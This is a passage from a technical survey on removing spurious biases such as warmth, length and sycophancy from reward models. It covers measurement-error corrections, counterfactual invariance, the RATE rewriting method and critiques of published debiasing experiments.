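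*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the danger of sharing error rates between two groups, in this case the answers of two language models being compared for accuracy. On biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate of the accuracy difference with the wrong sign. The correction divides any mismatch in the rates by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a weaker classifier magnifies the mismatch more.

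### From one percentage to a whole penalty

To correct the penalty, the developer needs the distributions of scores among truly warm and truly neutral responses. If the classifier's errors are non-differential, the correction is easy but achieves little. The developer divides the penalty by the attenuation factor (or by its square, for the squared MMD), which is equivalent to raising $\lambda$. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, the correction for the squared MMD multiplies $\lambda$ by 2.8 if half of the responses are warm, and by about 13 if a tenth are. The noise in each minibatch grows by the same factor.

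Classifier errors related to the score are the ones that need correcting, and a single pair of error rates can't correct them. In the earlier example with 100 missed warm responses, the true gap was 40 points but the measured gap was zero, and dividing zero by 0.6 still gives zero.

The developer can instead audit each band of scores separately:

| | Labelled warm | Of these, truly warm | Labelled neutral | Of these, truly warm |
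|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Low scores | 400 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

Of the 500 truly warm responses, 200 score high, or 40%. No neutral responses do, so the correction recovers the hidden gap of 40 percentage points. The calculation uses predictive values because specificity is undefined in the high band, which contains no neutral responses. Without it, the matrix of error rates can't be inverted. But predictive values only apply to the data that people audited. Pearl prefers sensitivity and specificity, which are calculated within each true class, because they are more likely to hold in other data.

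A real score needs more than two bands. Ten bands, two preference labels and two proxy labels make 40 groups, so auditing 30 responses in each would require 1,200 human labels. Even then, the margin of error for a predictive value of 80% would be about 14 percentage points in each group.

The error rates in each band also change during training. Once the penalty starts to work, responses move between bands, and the reward model may start giving higher scores to forms of warmth that the classifier misses. The developer therefore has to rescore the audited responses with the current reward model and recalculate the rates, perhaps every few hundred steps. People don't have to label the responses again, because their true tone doesn't change.

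The main alternatives avoid inverting a matrix:

| Method | Main cost | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a random subset, proxy labels on the rest | Hundreds or thousands of human labels | The developer knows each response's chance of human labelling |
| Classifier probabilities | Almost none | Among responses with the same probability, true tone is unrelated to the score |
| Several classifiers | One more labelling run per classifier | They miss different responses |
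| Controlled rewriting | One or two generated texts per response | The rewrite changes the tone and nothing else |

### Combining human and proxy labels

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. People label a random subset of texts, and each text $i$ has a known, non-zero probability $\pi_i$ of being in it. Let $R_i$ be 1 for texts in the subset and 0 for the rest, $Z_i$ the human label and $\hat g_i$ a prediction of it, which can be based on the classifier's output. The corrected label is

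$$\tilde Z_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Z_i - \hat g_i)$$

If people label one text in ten, a warm response that the classifier missed gets a value of 10 if it was labelled by a person and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1. A neutral response that the classifier wrongly labelled warm gets −9 if a person labelled it and 1 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 0. The values are therefore right on average for every response, however biased the classifier is.

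This property holds for each response separately, so it also holds within every score band, and the developer doesn't have to estimate error rates by band. In the example, about 10 of the 100 missed warm responses would be in the subset. They would add 100 to the count of warm responses with high scores, which restores the 40-point gap. The result is noisy, though. If only 6 were in the subset, the estimated gap would be 27 points.

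Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In a misinformation dataset, shares estimated directly from a language model's labels were off by 9 points. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had no noticeable bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the language model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone, so the model's labels added almost nothing.

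Their proofs concern labels used as the outcome of a regression. In a penalty, the labels define the groups, and the reward model trains on the result. Suppose people audit 1,200 of 100,000 responses by labelling them. A batch of 256 contains about three audited responses, and if the classifier mislabelled one of them, that response gets a value of about 83 or −82, enough to dominate the batch. Drawing more audited responses into each batch solves this, but the reward model then sees the same responses repeatedly. It could learn to equalise the groups' scores on those 1,200 and remain biased on the rest. The developer should therefore keep some audited responses out of training and compute the corrected penalty on them as a check.

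Researchers have tried a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, on reward models, but to correct preference labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + w\,\big(\mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{rest}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{human subset}}\big)$$

The first term uses human choices on a small set of pairs. The bracket is the difference between the loss under AI choices on the remaining pairs and on the human-labelled pairs. This difference is zero on average, so it reduces noise without adding bias. Training recomputes all three terms at every step, so the correction always reflects the current model.

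Frankel and colleagues prove that the noise in such unbiased corrections generally can't fall below a level set by the number of human labels in the batch, however many AI labels are added. Their own method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise, and adjusts the balance during training. They trained the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork, with human labels on 1% of pairs and simulated AI labels that were wrong 20% of the time. Their method reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the human labels alone.

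Another experiment used real AI labels from a smaller reward model whose disagreements with people were mostly about verbosity and formatting. With human labels on 5% of pairs, the method's accuracy was 76%, compared with 72% for the unbiased correction. The method still beat the human labels alone by 5 points when the AI labels came from an untrained model that agreed with people half the time. This is hard to explain, because such labels should contain almost no useful information.

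The unbiased version seems safer for a causal penalty. Frankel and colleagues accept bias from the AI labels, and when the labels are for tone, that bias could leave in place the preference for warmth that the penalty is meant to remove.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds weights for cases where the human-labelled responses came from a different language model. Similar weights could help a developer whose audit covers an older dataset. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports the largest gains where the AI labels agreed least with people. Both papers correct preference labels, and neither tests a penalty on an attribute.

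### Using the classifier's probabilities

If a classifier assigns a 60% probability that a response is warm, labeling the response "warm" discards the uncertainty. Soft labels keep it by counting the response as 0.6 warm and 0.4 neutral. This avoids an arbitrary threshold and takes almost no extra work, but it does not solve the problem of measurement error.

Suppose the classifier gives every response it labels warm a probability of 0.8 and every other response 0.2. In the example with the hidden 40-point gap, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the responses labeled warm and 20% of the others are truly warm. Each soft group still has 20% high scores, so the penalty remains zero. The probabilities would have to be calibrated within each score band, and checking that requires the same human labels as before.

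Soft labels can even make the penalty weaker than hard labels do when the errors are non-differential. If 40% of warm responses score high whether or not the classifier detects them, and no neutral ones do, the measured gap is 24 points with hard labels and only 14 with soft labels. Frankel and colleagues allow soft AI verdicts when they train reward models, but those verdicts are about which response is better. Soft tone labels are more useful as the prediction $\hat g_i$ in the previous method, where human labels correct their errors.

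### Using several classifiers

A second classifier helps if it detects warmth that the first one misses. If each misses 20% of warm responses and the misses are independent, both miss only 4%. Flagging a response when either classifier does would lower specificity from 0.8 to 0.64, so computing a separate penalty for each classifier and adding the two is probably better. The reward model could then most easily give an unpenalized bonus to the 4% of warm responses that neither classifier detects.

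Pearl shows that in linear models, two independent proxies can sometimes replace an audit. The same idea works for two classifiers $A$ and $B$ and an indicator $H$ for a high score, if all three are independent given the true tone:

$$(\text{true gap})^2 \times \pi(1-\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,H)\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,H)}{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of responses that are truly warm. If half are warm, the true gap is 40 points and both classifiers have an accuracy of 0.8, then the covariances are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09, and the formula gives the correct gap of 40 points. If the classifiers make identical mistakes, the covariance between them rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the formula gives 24 points, the same as one uncorrected classifier.

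Two language models that read the same text probably do not make independent errors. In the tutoring study, for example, both judges passed the same sycophantic responses. A word list and a language model are more likely to err on different responses. Egami and colleagues' method accepts any number of classifiers without requiring independence, because it uses human labels to correct whatever errors remain. Neither Egami and colleagues nor Pearl tested multiple classifiers on a reward model.

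### Setting the tone by rewriting

The developer can also avoid classifying tone by having a language model write a warm and a neutral version of the same response. Each version's label comes from the instruction used to write it, and the penalty can be the squared difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions. Because both versions have the same content, the comparison doesn't depend on which kinds of writers happened to write warmly.

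Setting the attribute by instruction is the only alternative that the experiments described here have applied to attributes in reward models. Kim and colleagues did this with length rewrites and Bharadwaj and colleagues with exaggerated responses, but both trained on preference pairs rather than with a penalty.

Rewriting replaces the classifier's errors with the rewriter's, and it covers only the kinds of warmth the rewriter produces. The developer can widen that range by giving the rewriter examples of warm responses the classifier missed in the audit.

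## Testing whether the trained reward model still responds to the attribute

Classifier errors can bring the penalty to zero while a large bias remains, as in the example with 100 missed warm responses. Even with perfect tone labels, equal score distributions don't show that changing a response's tone wouldn't change its score. The developer has to test this by changing the tone of some responses and scoring them again.

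### What equal scores leave open

Suppose a reward model gives high scores to half of the warm responses and half of the neutral ones. Every tone label is right, and nothing else in the data is related to tone. Three very different reward models fit these facts:

| How the score depends on tone | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in either tone | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Low in either tone | 50% | 25% | 0% |
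| High only if warm | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| High only if neutral | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Scores that would change with tone | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The marginal penalty is zero for all three models. Model C could be the reward model from the earlier example, which favours warmth on bereavement questions and neutrality on tax questions. Splitting the data by topic would reveal this pattern, but the same kind of pattern could depend on a property that nobody has recorded.

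Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work through this two-variable case in general. Let $p$ be the share of responses that score low, which is the same in both tones, and let $\lambda$ be the share that would score low in either tone. Then

$$\text{share that would change} = 2(p - \lambda), \qquad \max(0,\,2p-1) \le \lambda \le p$$

The data determine $p$ but not $\lambda$, and only $\lambda = p$ gives invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions bounds how often a yes/no prediction would change. Knowing $p$ gives only a weak bound. If 10% of responses score high, at most 20% of scores can change, and if 20% do, every high score depends on tone.

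*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a similar example with continuous scores. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution within each tone, and the developer subtracts each tone's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both tones then have the same distribution, so the penalty is zero. If a neutral response has an adjusted score of 1, its warm version would score $\rho$ on average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores. If $\rho = 0.5$, the warm version would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The developer can't determine $\rho$ from a dataset that contains each response in only one tone, even if the tones were assigned at random.

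Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap, describing independence as necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and as in some sense the closest substitute that observational data allow. In their experiments, the matching penalty made classifiers less sensitive to altered suffixes and adjectives, which supports using independence as a substitute.

The two positions are compatible because Fawkes and Evans ask what independence proves about an arbitrary model, while Veitch and colleagues trained particular networks to satisfy it. A network can probably ignore a meaningless suffix more easily than it can respond to it in opposite ways that cancel out. But Veitch and colleagues could tell that sensitivity had fallen only because they altered the reviews and ran the classifier again.

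Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. A change of tone can affect nearly every word of a response, which would leave the reward model little to use. Language may be an exception, because a writer can reword an entire answer without changing its facts. Still, a small effect of the attribute on the reward is a more realistic target than no effect.

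### Why group averages and single rewrites mislead

A reward model will score any text the developer gives it, so the only missing ingredient is the other version of each response. With both versions, the developer could calculate the average effect of warmth directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the warm and neutral versions of the same response.

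Existing warm and neutral responses may also differ in quality, so comparing their average scores doesn't isolate the effect of warmth on the reward model's scores. If the model added 0.4 points for warmth, but the neutral responses came from better writers whose content earned an extra 0.4 points, the two averages would be equal.

Pooling responses across prompts can also hide a bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to one benchmark, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

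Rewriting each response in the other tone avoids comparing different writers, but the rewriter may change other things. Suppose a warm response contains typos. Its content is worth 5 points, the reward model adds 0.5 for warmth, and the typos cost 1 point:

| Version | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, warm | Yes | 4.5 |
| Rewritten as neutral | No | 5.0 |
| Rewritten again as warm | No | 5.5 |

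The rewriter also fixed the typos, so comparing the original with the first rewrite makes warmth appear to lower the score by 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, an increase of 0.5.

### RATE: comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, turn this second comparison into a general method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. It has four steps:

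1. Label each response in a test set as warm or neutral.
2. Have a language model rewrite it in the opposite tone and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back into the original tone.
4. Score both rewrites, subtract the neutral score from the warm one, and average the differences.

Write $\text{Re}(y, z)$ for response $y$ rewritten to have tone $z$. The difference for response $i$ is

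$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - r\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is warm} \\[4pt] r\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - r\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is neutral} \end{cases}$$

The average of all the $\delta_i$ estimates the effect of warmth. The calculation does not use the original response's score. Averaging separately over originally warm and originally neutral responses gives the effect for each group, and the two effects can differ.

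Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a response warm as when it makes one neutral. The second is that these changes add to the score without interacting with tone or content:

$$r(x,y) = g(x, z, c) + h(x, e)$$

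Here $z$ is the tone, $c$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $e$ is everything it might change by accident. Both rewrites draw $e$ from the same distribution, so the $h$ terms cancel on average, leaving the difference in $g$ between the two tones. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient, and that they intend the theorem only to show that the method can work.

The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

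### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect.

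Across the dataset, the group averages and the single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the experimenters added more typos. RATE stayed close to zero.

In another test, the "reward model" was a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive but not to its length. The experimenters resampled about 9,000 reviews to strengthen the link between length and sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the link grew stronger, the difference in average score between long and short reviews changed greatly. Both rewriting methods estimated length's effect as near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while RATE's did not. RATE worked even when the test set had no short positive reviews, because the rewriter created them.

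With real reward models, the true effect is unknown. The estimated effects of length were much smaller with RATE than with group averages, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing group averages. They also examined a reward model built to correct length bias and other biases in an earlier model. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model might have started to penalise complexity.

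Developers still have reason to consider length. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting, and the preference models they tested still chose the more verbose version in 60.1% of pairs. The two results can both hold, because a reward model's response to length probably depends on what the extra words contain.

### When RATE's assumptions fail

Making a response warmer often makes it longer. Suppose the rewriter adds 40 words whenever it makes a response warm and removes 40 whenever it makes one neutral. If the score rises by 0.01 per word, RATE will overestimate the effect of warmth by 0.4. The second rewrite can't correct this, because the warm version is longer in every pair.

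Reber and colleagues suggest checking for uncancelled errors by linking the attribute to another property in the test set, as they did with typos, and seeing whether the estimate changes. That check would miss this error, which stays at 0.4 however long the original responses are. A better check is to compare the two rewrites on everything a program can measure, such as length, formatting and reading level. If the warm versions are consistently longer, the developer can tell the rewriter to keep the length fixed, then discard the pairs in which it fails.

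Sometimes the extra words are part of the attribute. A condolence letter may become warmer by gaining a sentence of sympathy, and deleting that sentence to equalise the length would undo the change. The developer has to decide what counts as warmth and write the instruction accordingly. Reber and colleagues note that changing the instruction changes the attribute being tested.

Length is hard to isolate. In one example, a user lists the advantages of solid-state drives, starting with "Smaller form factors available". GPT-4o's longer version explains each point. When GPT-4o shortened that version, it kept some of the new material, including the remark that small drives are ideal for compact devices. The original scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163. A single rewrite gives a length effect of 0.040 and RATE gives 0.010, but even the smaller figure may partly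 reflect the added explanations rather than length.

The assumption about direction also fails if the rewriter improves the text a little more on each pass. Suppose the second pass adds polish that raises the reward by 0.2 points. RATE then overestimates the effect by 0.2 for responses that were originally warm and underestimates it by 0.2 for those that were originally neutral. The errors cancel if the two groups are the same size. If 80% of the responses were originally warm, the overall estimate would be 0.12 too high.

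Interactions cause a different error. If the reward model adds 0.5 for warmth in polished writing but only 0.2 in careless writing, and the rewriter polishes everything, the RATE estimate will be 0.5 even for a dataset of careless responses.

Some responses have no sensible opposite version. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to make it positive and then negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites and used only datasets where the attribute made sense throughout. They concede that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

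### Setting up the test

The developer should test on prompts that the reward model didn't see in training. If the training data included rewrites by a language model, a different language model should write the test versions, since the reward model may have learned to recognise the first model's style.

It helps to decide in advance how large an effect is acceptable. A bonus of 0.1 raises a response's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to 52.5%, which many developers might accept. If the differences for individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.9, about 1,250 responses are enough to estimate the average effect to within 0.05. The model passes if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A non-significant result from 50 responses would be only weak evidence that the effect is that small.

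The average difference can be zero even when tone has large effects in opposite directions, as with Model C, so the developer should also check the spread of the differences. Some of that spread comes from the rewriting itself. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that 21 of 26 reward models failed its tests with altered prompts and restyled responses, so a score may change for reasons unrelated to warmth. To measure this noise, the developer can have the rewriter produce two neutral versions of each response. If the standard deviation of the score differences is 0.3 between the two neutral versions and 0.9 between the warm and neutral versions, most of the spread comes from tone.

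Evaluators should also split the results by prompt type. Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy from reward models by deleting the direction associated with agreement from their hidden states. For one model, the rate at which a user's wrong suggestion overturned a right answer fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on a general knowledge benchmark but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths problems.

A remaining effect isn't always a fault. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but human preferences were similar. After retraining against the bias, reward models disagreed with people about lists in 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%. When an attribute is only sometimes spurious, the developer should have people judge a sample of the same pairs and check for over-correction as well as remaining bias.

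### Four tests and what their failures point to

To test whether the reward model still rewards warmth that the training classifier missed, the developer collects responses that people labelled warm in the audit but the classifier labelled neutral. The rewriter uses these responses as examples, and the developer estimates the effects of detected and missed warmth separately. A bonus only for missed warmth points to measurement error. If both kinds get a similar bonus, the classifier is probably not the main problem. The penalty may have been too weak, or there may be an overlap problem, with too few good neutral and bad warm responses in the training data for the penalty to work.

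**Human-labelled attributes.** People label the tone of a held-out sample, and the developer recalculates the penalty with their labels, using the same marginal or conditional comparison as in training. Together with the rewriting test, this helps to separate measurement error from confounding:

| Score gap with human labels | Effect of rewriting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Measurement error if the gap is small with the classifier's labels; otherwise a weak penalty or poor overlap |
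| Large | Small | Confounding: the groups differ in quality or something else that affects the score |
| Small | Large | Confounding: another difference between the groups offsets the bonus |
| Small | Small | No bias detected, unless opposite effects cancel |

When the gap between the groups is large but rewriting the tone has little effect on the reward, the developer should not raise $\lambda$. The reward model already barely responds to tone, and a stronger penalty would push it to stop responding to whatever else separates the groups. The developer should also check whether the penalty matches how the data were generated.

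**Reversed correlations.** If good responses were mostly warm in training, the developer builds a test set in which good responses are mostly neutral, with people judging quality independently. Veitch and colleagues did this with product reviews. The label matched the sentiment 30% of the time in their training data and up to 80% of the time in the test sets. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy as the correlation changed than unpenalised ones did, but were slightly less accurate on data like the training data.

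*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena to build a test set in which style and preference conflict. Before debiasing, five reward models chose the preferred response 33% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

Reversed pairs can be harder for other reasons, so the direction of the mistakes matters. A reward model that still favours warmth will mostly err by choosing the warm response, while one that is bad at judging quality will err in both directions. Mistakes concentrated in combinations that were rare in training are probably due to poor overlap. If those combinations were common, the developer should suspect a hidden common cause or preference labels influenced by warmth. Choosing too many bad neutral responses over good warm ones suggests over-correction.

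Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how an effect measured by RATE will carry over to a language model trained on that reward. To find out, the developer has to train one, or at least have a language model write many responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. This second method, called best-of-N selection, takes less compute than training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated on a fixed test distribution can always show whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias to another attribute or reduced quality, even if the measure includes the true quality of every response. In their proof, the reward model and the test data stay the same, and the outcome depends on which language model the developer starts from. They also prove that developers can distinguish these outcomes by comparing responses from language models trained on the original and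 corrected scores, if they measure both true quality and the other spurious attributes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models.

In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The damage appeared only in the extra measures. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the length penalty changed neither.

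To test for changes in tone, people and the training classifier should both label a sample of the trained model's responses. If people find more warmth but the classifier doesn't, the problem is measurement error. If both find more, and the new responses are of a kind missing from the preference data, the problem is poor overlap. A rise in another attribute, such as agreement with the user, suggests that it shared a cause with warmth in the data that the developer hadn't listed. If quality falls while the tracked attributes stay the same, the penalty has probably removed something useful. That can happen because good content and warmth shared a cause, or because the classifier mistook good writing for warmth. Recalculating the penalty with human labels can help show which.

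## Which assumptions the published experiments tested

Several published tests of debiasing use a spurious phrase that the experimenters planted in the data. Planting a phrase is a good way to find out whether a method can work at all, but it also makes the attribute labels perfect and often guarantees overlap. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a reward model whose tone labels come from an imperfect classifier.

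### A planted phrase

Wang and colleagues tested their two penalties on sycophancy, reviews, length and discrimination. For sycophancy, they built 1,727 examples by adding "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open language model, on the chosen responses, trained reward models with and without a penalty, and then trained the language model further on each reward model's scores. They sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured how often the phrase appeared. The reported rate was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

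All three assumptions held by design, at least for the conditional penalty. The experimenters knew exactly which responses contained the phrase. About 345 pairs had it in the rejected response, so every combination had examples. Whether a response got the phrase depended only on its label, which is the situation the conditional penalty fits.

The weaker result for the marginal penalty is harder to explain. The penalty, if fully enforced, would have favoured deducting reward for the phrase, because chosen responses contained it four times as often as rejected ones. The language model should then have used the phrase less than under the conditional penalty. Perhaps training enforced the marginal penalty only partly because it conflicted so much with the preference labels.

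The rates are ambiguous because Wang and colleagues first describe checking whether the phrase appears in any of a prompt's 50 responses, but then describe the results as the share of prompts for which all 50 contained it. If "any" is right, the conditional penalty brought the phrase down to between 0.4% and 20% of all responses, but if "all" is right, the share could be from 20% to 98%.

It would also help to know how often the language model used the phrase before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses had already trained it to open this way, and a reward model that ignored the phrase would do little to change that. A very low final rate would therefore suggest that the reward model had started to penalise the phrase.

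The experiment also did not test agreement with a mistaken user. The user in its prompts is always right, so a language model that drops the phrase has only stopped confirming true statements.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, compared this penalty with their own method on data that included mistaken users. In the training data, they added the phrase to 80% of the good responses to users who were right and to 20% of the bad responses to users who were wrong. In the test sets, they changed these proportions until the phrase appeared mostly in responses that agreed with a mistaken user. In the worst case, accuracy was 47% for an unpenalised reward model, 54% for the penalised one and 63% for their own method, compared with 49% for random scores.

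The reward models were small networks that took text representations from BERT as input, and the experimenters didn't train a language model on the scores, so this was not a replication. They gave the penalty a fair chance by choosing the best of five values of $\lambda$. The training data may have been part of the problem. The phrase appears on both good and bad responses overall, but only on good ones when the user was right and only on bad ones when the user was wrong, so the data would fail an overlap check split by prompt type.

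### Reviews that tie praise to one concept

In the review tests, each prompt contains a review and a question about whether it is positive or negative. The correct label is the chosen response and the wrong label is the rejected one. Wang and colleagues filtered each dataset so that every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food in the Yelp restaurant reviews. A model could then learn to answer "positive" whenever a review mentions food.

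The training data contain no positive reviews without food, so overlap between the concept and the sentiment fails. Overlap between the concept and response quality still holds, because every review comes with one right and one wrong answer. This also makes the shortcut hard for the penalty to detect.

Suppose a reward model gives "positive" a score of 1 and "negative" a score of −1 if the review mentions food, and does the reverse if it doesn't. Every review then contributes one score of 1 and one of −1, so reviews that mention food have the same distribution of scores as reviews that don't. The marginal penalty is therefore zero, even though the scores don't depend on sentiment. The conditional penalty can detect the shortcut only if some negative reviews also mention food, because the correct answer to those reviews gets a score of −1.

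The results on Yelp were still strong. The table gives averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how far a mention shifts the model's prediction, regardless of direction.

| Dataset and measure | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Yelp, bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
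| IMDB, bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes, accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Amazon shoes, bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Equalising scores doesn't explain why the marginal penalty did so well on Yelp. The penalty may have acted on the reward model's internal representation, which could have removed information about food directly. Wang and colleagues describe comparing representations across bins, although their loss formula compares scores.

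The unpenalised model may have failed for some other reason. An accuracy of 70% is low for an 8-billion-parameter model judging restaurant reviews. Mentioning price also pushed it towards "positive" by 18.9 points and mentioning food by only 7.3, although food was the concept the experimenters had tied to praise. If the penalty mainly stabilised training, the large gains provide little evidence about whether it removes a shortcut.

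On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias but left accuracy not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Low bias is weak evidence of successful debiasing at that accuracy, because a reward model that gave random scores had the least bias in the similar test by Ng and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work. One possible explanation is that the conditional penalty was too strong on IMDB, where they set it three times as high as on the other two datasets. Another is that the conditional penalty divides each batch of 64 into smaller groups, which makes its estimates noisier. A third is that praise and criticism in film reviews aren't equally easy to recognise. A good reward model would then be more confident about one of them, and the penalty could suppress that difference because all the praise came with one concept.

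Ng and colleagues removed overlap completely in their version. In their training data, every positive shoe review was about colour and every negative one about size. When they changed this pattern in the test sets, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy only from 31% to 34%, while their own method reached 60%. This is closer to what one would expect when the data can't separate sentiment from concept.

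### Length and demographic terms

In their experiment on length bias, Wang and colleagues trained 60 language models with different bin counts, values of $\lambda$ and limits on how far each model could move from its starting point. They compared these with 56 models trained on ordinary reward scores, most of them with an explicit length penalty. The causal penalties generally gave a better combination of win rate and length. As $\lambda$ rose, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. That could mean less bias towards length or the beginning of a bias against it, and the experiment did not include a rewriting test, such as RATE, that could distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues also did not report whether every length bin contained both good and bad responses.

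The discrimination test has noisy attribute labels because the training bins came from word lists. The experimenters measured discrimination with a separate set of questions about decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. These questions either state the person's age, race and gender or suggest race and gender through a name. Average discrimination fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty.

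Most of the improvement came from the questions with names. The word lists contain no personal names, so the effect reached beyond the words used in training, which is encouraging. But with the conditional penalty, the gender measure on those questions worsened from 0.181 to 0.264. Nobody audited the word lists, so the test can't show how much labelling error the penalty tolerated.

### BiasReducer: editing a finished reward model

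BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, changes only the final layer of a finished reward model instead of adding a penalty to training. That layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state $h$. The method covers seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

For each attribute, BiasReducer learns a coordinate $z_a$, a number computed from the hidden state that should rise and fall with the attribute. It uses fixed text measurements, such as word count for length, to determine which naturally occurring differences the coordinate should follow. For most attributes, it also uses controlled rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute to determine which direction of the coordinate means more of it. A separate coordinate captures changes that the rewriter makes across many kinds of rewrite, so that they don't become part of the coordinates for attributes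 such as length or confidence.

BiasReducer then finds the direction in the hidden state that varies with the attribute, $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$, and reduces the final layer's weight vector $w$ along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the edit, and at $\lambda = 1$ the new score is uncorrelated with the coordinate on the source data. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects up to four edits from the responses and their scores, without preference labels.

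This relaxes part of the measurement assumption. The method doesn't rely on one classifier's label for each response, makes some allowance for faulty rewrites, and has no bins that can be empty. But the text measurements still have to capture the intended attributes, and a fixed rule that doesn't check facts can't tell sycophancy from justified agreement. The learned coordinates also match the text measurements imperfectly, with an average correlation of 0.55 on held-out data.

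The method still relies on the assumption about confounding. If careful writers in the source data also write longer answers, $C_a$ will contain some of the features of careful writing, and the edit will reduce the weight of those features. The two-point limit restricts the damage, but only the damage measured by preference labels, which may share the original bias.

Liu and colleagues tested the edits on five reward models:

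| Benchmark | Original accuracy | After editing | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
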